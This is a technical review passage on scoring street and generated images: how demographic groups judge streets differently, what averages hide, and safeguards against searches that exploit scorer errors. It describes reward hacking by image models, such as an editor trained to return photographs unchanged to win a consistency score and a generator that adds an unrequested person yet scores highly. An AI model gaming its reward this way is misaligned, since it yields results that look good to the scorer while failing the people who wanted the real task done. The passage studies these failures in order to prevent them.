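In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how groups differ in their judgments of city streets. They recruited 200 people each from Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States for their survey, SPECS. Each person made 50 choices between street photographs, five for each of ten questions, such as which place looked safer or better for cycling. The 400 photographs came from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco.

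Average scores differed significantly in eight comparisons between groups defined by gender, age, income, education or ethnicity. Men and women differed on safety in the combined sample, and Americans with low incomes differed on safety from those with middle and high incomes. There were no such differences in Chile or Singapore.

Some of these results may be due to chance. Ten questions, five characteristics and six samples (each country and all of them combined) allow up to 300 comparisons, although some groups had too few ratings to use. At the 5% level, 300 comparisons would produce about 15 false alarms. Quintana and colleagues avoid firm conclusions and present the results as a reason for further research.

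The survey could also have missed disagreement between men and women. In a pairwise survey, a win for one street is a loss for another, so a group's average over all the streets hardly depends on which streets it prefers. The two groups could rank the streets in opposite order and still have nearly the same average. Comparing their scores street by street would be a better test.

People also judged their own city differently from the others. Participants from Santiago rated the other four cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own, while the American participants rated the other cities 0.31 standard deviations less safe than San Francisco. The survey didn't name the cities, so people may have recognised familiar kinds of streets.

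Quintana and colleagues also tested a scorer trained on Place Pulse. Its median score was 15% above the participants' for safety and 71% above for liveliness. These gaps matter less for edits, because a constant excess cancels when the score before the edit is subtracted from the score after. The scorer and the participants also used different scales, since the scorer's output is ten times the probability that a street belongs with the top-rated examples.

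### What an average is good for, and what it hides

Averaging ratings is reasonable because a city can build only one version of a street, so it has to combine people's opinions, and one person's answer is a poor guide to everyone else's. If 60% of people prefer an edit, a single random rater agrees with the majority 60% of the time, while a majority vote among 25 random raters does so 85% of the time. When groups mostly agree, analysing them separately only makes each estimate noisier.

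An average rating can hide strong opposition within one group. Suppose an edit adds bright café signs to a quiet street. Visitors prefer the edited version in 75% of comparisons, but residents prefer it in only 20%. If 80% of the raters are visitors, the edit wins 64% of comparisons overall and looks like a success. If half of the raters are residents, it wins only 47.5%, even though each group's preferences are the same as before.

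Groups can also behave differently in places that look safe. *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?* combines predicted safety with mobile phone data from two Italian cities. Safer-looking areas had more activity by women and people over 50, but less by people under 30. This doesn't show that young people judged safety differently, since they may have gone where the bars were. But it suggests an edit meant to bring more people to a street could attract one age group and not another.

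Disagreement among raters can be informative. Taylor and colleagues cite a finding that photographs with widely varying votes on the competition website tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor learned only the average vote, so its score can't distinguish a picture that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the voters love and half hate, and it gives an edit search no basis for preferring either.

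Goree, in *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, objects to using average ratings as the standard for aesthetic scorers, because people's preferences are less stable than the models that predict them. He built a camera app with no shutter button, which takes a picture only when an aesthetic scorer rates the view highly. Users felt that the app worked when they could understand what the scorer favored, and found it random when they couldn't. This is a good way to discover what a scorer favors, but it doesn't show that the scorer's choices are good, since users would also easily understand one that always chose orange sunsets.

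For an edit to a shared street, researchers can report the average along with the result for each group the change would affect. Detecting a 60% preference within a group takes 194 independent choices from that group's own raters. Researchers should also name the groups before collecting ratings, because checking 20 groups at the 5% level can be expected to produce about one false alarm.

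## Safeguards during the search and their limits

No single restriction on the search prevents every false gain, because an edit can look realistic and score well without pleasing anyone. Engineers can penalise edits that stray too far, combine several scores, stop the search early, improve the scorer or check the chosen edit afterwards. Most tests of these safeguards used other scorers or language models as judges, so they are weaker evidence than tests with people.

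### Staying near the source and near natural pictures

For a source x and an edited version y, a search can maximise

f(y) − a × D(y, x) − b × U(y)

where f is the scorer. The preservation term D measures how far the edit has moved from the source, and the prior term U measures how unlike a natural picture it is. The numbers a and b set how heavily each penalty counts. FASTER, the editing method described earlier, combines the same three ingredients.

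The two penalties rule out different edits. Adding fine grain barely changes a photograph, so D stays small, but U should rise because natural photographs rarely contain that kind of grain. A beautiful photograph of another street has a small U but a large D.

If a generator makes pictures from random noise, engineers can estimate U by testing whether the noise still looks random. The generator received only noise from a standard normal distribution during training. A search that adjusts the noise can turn it into patterns the generator has never processed, and the pictures then get worse.

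Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, designed such a penalty for FLUX, a generator whose noise consists of 65,536 numbers. The penalty compares the numbers' mean and mean square with the expected values of 0 and 1, and their frequency spectrum with that of random noise. The spectrum matters because a checkerboard of +1s and −1s has exactly the right mean and mean square but isn't random. When the group started from a checkerboard, penalties that ignored the arrangement of the numbers left the pattern clearly visible after 10,000 steps.

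They then ran a gradient search for 500 steps to raise the LAION aesthetic score of generated animal pictures. Every 100 steps, they also scored the pictures with two held-out scorers, ImageReward and HPSv2 (an older version of HPSv3). Without a penalty, the aesthetic score rose while both held-out scores steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. With the new penalty, the search reached a higher aesthetic score in the same number of steps and did better on both held-out scores. Ye and colleagues likewise got higher scores by restricting their search to the coarse part of the noise, so restricting a search doesn't always lower the score it reaches.

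This experiment had no source photograph, so it tested only the prior term. In a separate demonstration, Hwang and colleagues combined their penalty with closeness to a source sketch, but they didn't maximise a score. They acknowledge that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is truly random. Even a perfect prior term would not rule out a realistic row of shrubs whose score is too high.

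Engineers can use similar penalties when they train the generator itself. Many current generators turn noise into a picture through a series of small moves. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that training for a preference score made these moves 5% to 15% longer. If every move is 10% longer, the energy of the generator's internal picture rises by about 20%, and the finished pictures tend to have too much contrast, over-sharpened edges and an unnatural white balance.

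Shortening the moves after training did not repair the pictures, because the rest of the network had adapted to longer moves. NormGuard penalises only the excess length, and does so during training. Language models rated the resulting images higher in quality, and most of the score gain remained. But the penalty targets only one symptom, and a generator can add an unwanted person to every picture without making longer moves.

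### Combining several scores

An edit that exploits one scorer's errors may not exploit another's, so engineers often select by several scores. If eight equally good scorers made independent errors, averaging their scores would cut the error variance to an eighth. In the earlier example with 100 edits of one photograph, a real spread of 0.2 and an error spread of 0.5, averaging would double the expected real gain from 0.19 to 0.38. If the errors of any two scorers had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would leave 56% of the error variance, and the expected real gain would be 0.24.

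Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, compared eight scorers with a combination of all of them. In the combination, each scorer ranks the candidates and the software adds up the ranks, which avoids mixing scores in different units. They used each method to guide a beam search on GenEval, the test of factual accuracy mentioned earlier. Some of the results, in per cent correct, were:

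| Scorer used for selection | Position | Counting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 59 | 57 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 13 | 50 | 59 |
| HPSv2 | 16 | 74 | 66 |
| ImageReward | 27 | 71 | 67 |
| Grounded SAM | 31 | 58 | 60 |
| All eight combined | 17 | 74 | 67 |

The combination had the best average rank across all measures, but most of those measures were the same scores it combined and used for selection. It only tied with ImageReward on GenEval's overall score.

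Averaging can let scorers that miss a fault outweigh those that detect it, as happened with position. Used alone, Grounded SAM, which locates objects in the picture and applies fixed rules, and ImageReward each improved position considerably. Averaged with six other scorers, they gave a result hardly better than no search. If only one scorer can detect a particular fault, it may be more useful as a separate test that every edit must pass.

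### When the best-scoring edit is no edit

Adding scores can also cause a new failure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained an image editor to raise two scores, each scaled from 0 to 1. Execution measures whether the edit follows the instruction, and consistency measures whether everything else stays the same. When the two scores were weighted equally, the editor learned to return the source image almost unchanged, which gave it nearly perfect consistency.

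They solved this by multiplying:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

Compare an unchanged picture, with execution 0 and consistency 1, to a clumsy attempt with execution 0.5 and consistency 0.4:

- Unchanged: the equal-weight sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, and the product is 0 × 1 = 0.
- Clumsy attempt: the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, and the product is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38.

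The sum favours doing nothing, while the product favours the attempt. A perfect edit would get 1 under either formula, but the editor has to learn through imperfect attempts, and under the sum these can score lower than leaving the picture alone. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum would narrowly favour this particular attempt, by 0.46 to 0.40. In the experiment, those weights reduced the problem without eliminating it. The grades on GEdit-Bench, a standard set of editing instructions, were:

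| Training reward | Following the instruction | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| Sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| Product | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The editor that had learned to leave photographs unchanged got the highest grade for visual quality, presumably because untouched photographs look natural. Someone who checked only realism and similarity to the source would have picked this editor, even though it was the worst. A search for a safer-looking street can also fail by leaving the image unchanged if the preservation term outweighs any score gain the search can achieve.

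Under the product, an edit that adds the requested lamp but replaces the whole street (execution 1, consistency 0) still scores 0.6, the same as an edit with execution 0.6 that preserves everything else perfectly. If the result must show the same street, requiring a minimum level of consistency is safer than giving a bonus for it.

When Zhao and colleagues rewarded an image generator only for agreement with the prompt, it produced a black silhouette of the requested object for some short prompts. They then multiplied the prompt-agreement score by a term for image quality.

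### What a held-out scorer can confirm

A held-out scorer can reveal errors in the scorer that guided the search, provided that its own errors are different. Suppose both scorers have an error spread of 0.5, and half of the error variance is common to both. With a real spread of 0.2, the best of 100 edits has an expected score gain of 1.35 and an expected real gain of 0.19. The held-out score rises by

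1.35 × (0.04 + 0.125) / 0.29 = 0.77

because the winning edit also benefits from the errors that the two scorers share. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the held-out scorer would predict that 68% of people prefer the edit, when about 55% do. If the errors were independent, the held-out score would rise by 0.19 on average, matching the real gain.

Scorers share errors when they learn from the same ratings or start from the same pretrained network, called the backbone. If the backbone discards small details when it encodes a picture, every scorer built on it may miss them. In the experiment by Hwang's group, the aesthetic predictor relies on CLIP, and HPSv2 is a version of CLIP. The HPSv2 score still fell when the search had no penalty, which is a useful warning. A rise would have been weaker evidence of success, since a shared error can raise both scores.

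Test material can also overlap with the scorer's training data. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for edited images on human ratings, including some for edits based on GEdit-Bench's 606 instructions. They used it to select 20,000 training examples from a collection of 46,000, trained an editor on them, and tested the editor on GEdit-Bench. Its overall grade was 7.09, compared with 6.78 after training on the full collection. GPT-4o did the grading, so the scorer did not assess its own choices. But the scorer had learned what people liked for those instructions, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

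A held-out scorer also loses its independence if engineers repeatedly use it to choose between searches. If they try 50 search settings and keep the one with the highest held-out score, they have selected for that scorer's errors as well.

### Penalties for uncertainty

If the scorer can estimate its own uncertainty u, the search can maximise

f(y) − k × u(y)

where k sets the caution. In the earlier example, an exposure change had a score gain of 1.0 and an error spread of 0.2, while an unusual recolouring had 1.3 and 0.8. With k = 1, the results are 0.8 and 0.5, so the search picks the exposure change, which also has the larger expected real gain.

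The uncertainty estimate has to reflect how poorly the scorer's training data covers an edit, rather than how much people disagree about it. EditReward predicts a score and a spread for each picture, but Wu and colleagues use the spread to account for inconsistent ratings during training, not to penalise edits in a search. A spread learned from such ratings will not necessarily widen for unfamiliar edits. For example, a scorer trained without badly over-sharpened faces could give one a high score with a narrow spread, even if everyone agrees that it is ugly.

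Another option is to train several scorers and use their disagreement as u. This works only where their errors differ, so training them on shared data weakens this safeguard, just as shared data weaken a held-out check. A strong search can also exploit errors in u by finding edits that all the scorers overrate.

Some training methods vary the strength of the penalty from picture to picture. Pan and colleagues mention GARDO, which combines a selective, adaptive penalty with an incentive for diverse pictures. Engineers who search for new molecules or materials with a learned model use a related technique during training. They look for designs that the model rates too highly and teach it to lower its predictions for them. For photographs, this could lower the scores of unusual edits that people would like.

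### Stopping early

Stopping early works if real improvements come first and damage comes later. In another test, Gao, Rezaei and colleagues used CLIPScore to guide searches of different lengths for 300 photo captions. They checked the results with two held-out scorers. CLIPScore is multiplied by 100 here:

| Search steps | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.85 | 0.35 | 4.51 |
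| 8 | 87.68 | 0.49 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 93.45 | 0.56 | 4.52 |
| 64 | 98.33 | 0.60 | 4.49 |
| 128 | 104.15 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| 256 | 111.48 | 0.43 | 4.41 |

From 64 to 256 steps, CLIPScore rose by another 13 points while ImageReward lost most of its gain over the shortest search. Judged by ImageReward, 64 steps was about right, but CLIPScore rose steadily and so gave no indication of where to stop.

A fixed target score is not a reliable stopping rule either, because the quality of the result can also depend on how the search reached that score. A search with 16 evenly spaced steps reached a CLIPScore of 90.08 and an ImageReward of 0.55. Another, with nine steps mostly near the start of the picture's construction, reached almost the same CLIPScore, 90.04, but an ImageReward of only 0.33.

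Early stopping cannot help if the first edit already exploits the scorer. For example, the software may start by adding shrubs to a neglected street, which can raise the score without improving the intended property. Pan and colleagues also report that early stopping does not explain NormGuard's improvement in image quality, so a targeted penalty can improve quality in ways that a shorter run does not.

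### Scorers that are harder to exploit

Repairing a known flaw, as de Oliveira and colleagues did for PESQ, does not fix undiscovered ones. Another approach replaces a single opaque score with explicit criteria, called rubrics. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) derived rubrics from only 256 pairs of generated images with known human preferences.

Their method asks a language model to explain each preference and turn the explanation into general rules. A second model, which takes images and text as input, estimates the probability that an image satisfies each rule. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict people's choices and discards rules that add little. The final score is the weighted sum of the probabilities for the remaining rules. The method then looks for image pairs that this score ranks wrongly, derives new rules from them, and repeats the process.

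With Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, the learned rules matched human preferences on 62.5% of pairs in a new benchmark, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 did better, at 74.0% to 63.9%. The rules seem to generalize better to unfamiliar pictures, though the difference on the new benchmark is small.

Training a generator on HPSv3 produced a clear case of scorer exploitation. The prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person the prompt had not mentioned and still got a high score. The generator trained on the rules drew the requested objects without the person.

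Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to pick the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. The pictures came from the original generator and from versions trained on an ordinary preference score, on rules from an older method, and on the new rules. People chose the picture from the version trained on the new rules in 44.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported 95% confidence interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is probably too narrow because there were only 20 prompts. If answers about the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 37% to 53%, which is still well above chance. However, the test used new pictures, not edits of existing ones.

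A scorer for edits should compare the result with the source. EditReward takes the source, the instruction and the edited picture as input. Training on more than 200,000 preference pairs based on expert ratings raised one version's agreement with human judgments on an older benchmark from 40.5% to 64.0%.

That benchmark compares the outputs of different editors, whereas a search usually has to choose between similar outputs of one editor. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) presents a harder test with 2,251 pairs, many of them made by the same editor from the same instruction. The test includes only pairs on which five experts agreed unanimously. Selected accuracies were:

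| Scorer | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| EditScore, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| EditReward | 55.2% | not scored | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% | 44.6% | 74.3% |

Some accuracy figures are far below 50%, probably because ties count as errors. Gemini, a general model, was much better than EditReward at judging whether an edit followed the instruction, but worse at judging visual quality. EditScore, another scorer built for edits, was about twice as accurate as its backbone at judging whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same.

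EditReward averaged 56.0% on these pairs, compared with 64.0% on the older benchmark. Edits by the same editor may be harder to tell apart, which could explain the drop, but the instructions were also harder. None of these scorers learned to judge how safe a street looks, so even high accuracy here would not validate a safety score.

### Checks by a model that reads images and text

Validity checks often use a general vision-language model, which reads images and text. These models are fairly good at detecting whether the requested change is present (execution), but worse at finding unwanted changes elsewhere (consistency). In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on a five-point scale differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.66 points for execution and 1.12 for consistency. They found that general models often missed small changes and so scored edits too high.

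The same models described differences between two pictures better than they graded them. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a model list the differences and gave this list to the model that assigned the scores. A smaller scorer trained on the resulting data had average errors of 0.53 for execution and 0.73 for consistency.

Models can also misjudge the size of a change. In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to break each instruction into requirements for what should change, what should stay the same, and what quality the result should have. At first, it could accept an edit meant to move an object to the left of a figure even though the object had barely moved. Further training on about 10,000 human preference pairs helped bring its accuracy on a benchmark of edited pictures to 82.2%.

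A check with a low error rate may still fail when the search tries many candidates, because a single faulty edit that it misses can be selected. Suppose 5% of candidate edits contain a fault that gives them the highest scores, and the check misses one faulty edit in ten. With 100 candidates, the chance that a faulty edit passes the check and is selected is 39%, down from 99% without the check. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 99% even with the check.

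A check's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. With more detailed scoring instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on part of EditReward-Compass rose by about 13 percentage points. Engineers should therefore test a check on edits that people have already judged, including edits from a strong search, before relying on it. As the street-view pilot illustrates, even a perfect check cannot show whether a valid edit changes people's judgement.

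### Asking people about the edits the search finds

Human ratings of the edited pictures can correct errors that other safeguards leave untouched. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the search and save edits with high, middling and low scores.
2. Show people each edit beside its original, and ask which one has more of the property in question.
3. Add the answers to the original ratings and retrain the scorer.
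4. Search again with the new scorer, and test the results on people whose answers the training did not use.

The sample should include more than the top edits, because the scorer also has to learn which changes help. Keeping the original ratings reduces the risk that the scorer becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. A speech scorer lost accuracy on ordinary recordings when Alavi and Williamson retrained it on attacked ones.

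This loop can correct a misleading cue. In the earlier greenery example, people judged only upkeep, but adding one standard deviation of greenery raised the score by 0.5. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that increase means the scorer predicts that 62% of people will prefer the greener version, when the true share is 50%. About 130 independent choices would usually be enough to distinguish the two shares.

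Retraining a whole scorer takes more data. If five people each compare 2,000 edits with their originals, they make 10,000 choices, which take about 28 hours in total at ten seconds each, not counting recruitment and attention checks. Speech takes longer because people have to listen to both recordings. Each new round of the search can also find new errors, so more ratings may be needed each time.

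MetricGAN's retraining is a similar loop, except that PESQ supplies the new ratings automatically. Kao and colleagues came closer to human judgement by repeatedly looking for preference pairs that their rules ranked wrongly. Using these pairs instead of random ones raised accuracy on the new benchmark from 60.3% to 61.3% with one set of preferences and from 59.4% to 61.0% with another. But the pairs already had human labels and did not come from a search for high-scoring edits. The small improvement therefore suggests that difficult examples are useful, but it does not measure what the full loop would achieve.

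The following table matches each safeguard to the false gains it can reduce and those it can leave in place.

| Safeguard | False gains it can reduce | False gains that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near the source | A different place or person, lost content | Small signal changes, such as grain |
| Staying near natural pictures | Distortion, grain, implausible colours | Realistic edits that add a misleading cue |
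| Combining scores | Errors that only some scorers make, loss of another measured property | Errors that the scorers share |
| Held-out scorer | Errors specific to the scorer used in the search | Errors common to both scorers |
| Uncertainty penalty | Errors on edits that the scorer recognises as unfamiliar | Errors made with high confidence |
| Early stopping | Damage that appears late in the search | False gains from the first steps |
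| Scorer with explicit rules or trained on edits | Faults covered by its rules or training examples | Faults that a stronger search finds later |
| Check by a vision-language model | Missing changes, obvious damage | Subtle side effects, misleading cues in valid edits |
| New human ratings and retraining | Any error visible in the raters' choices, including misleading cues | Errors on edits nobody has rated, and gaps between judgement and the intended property |
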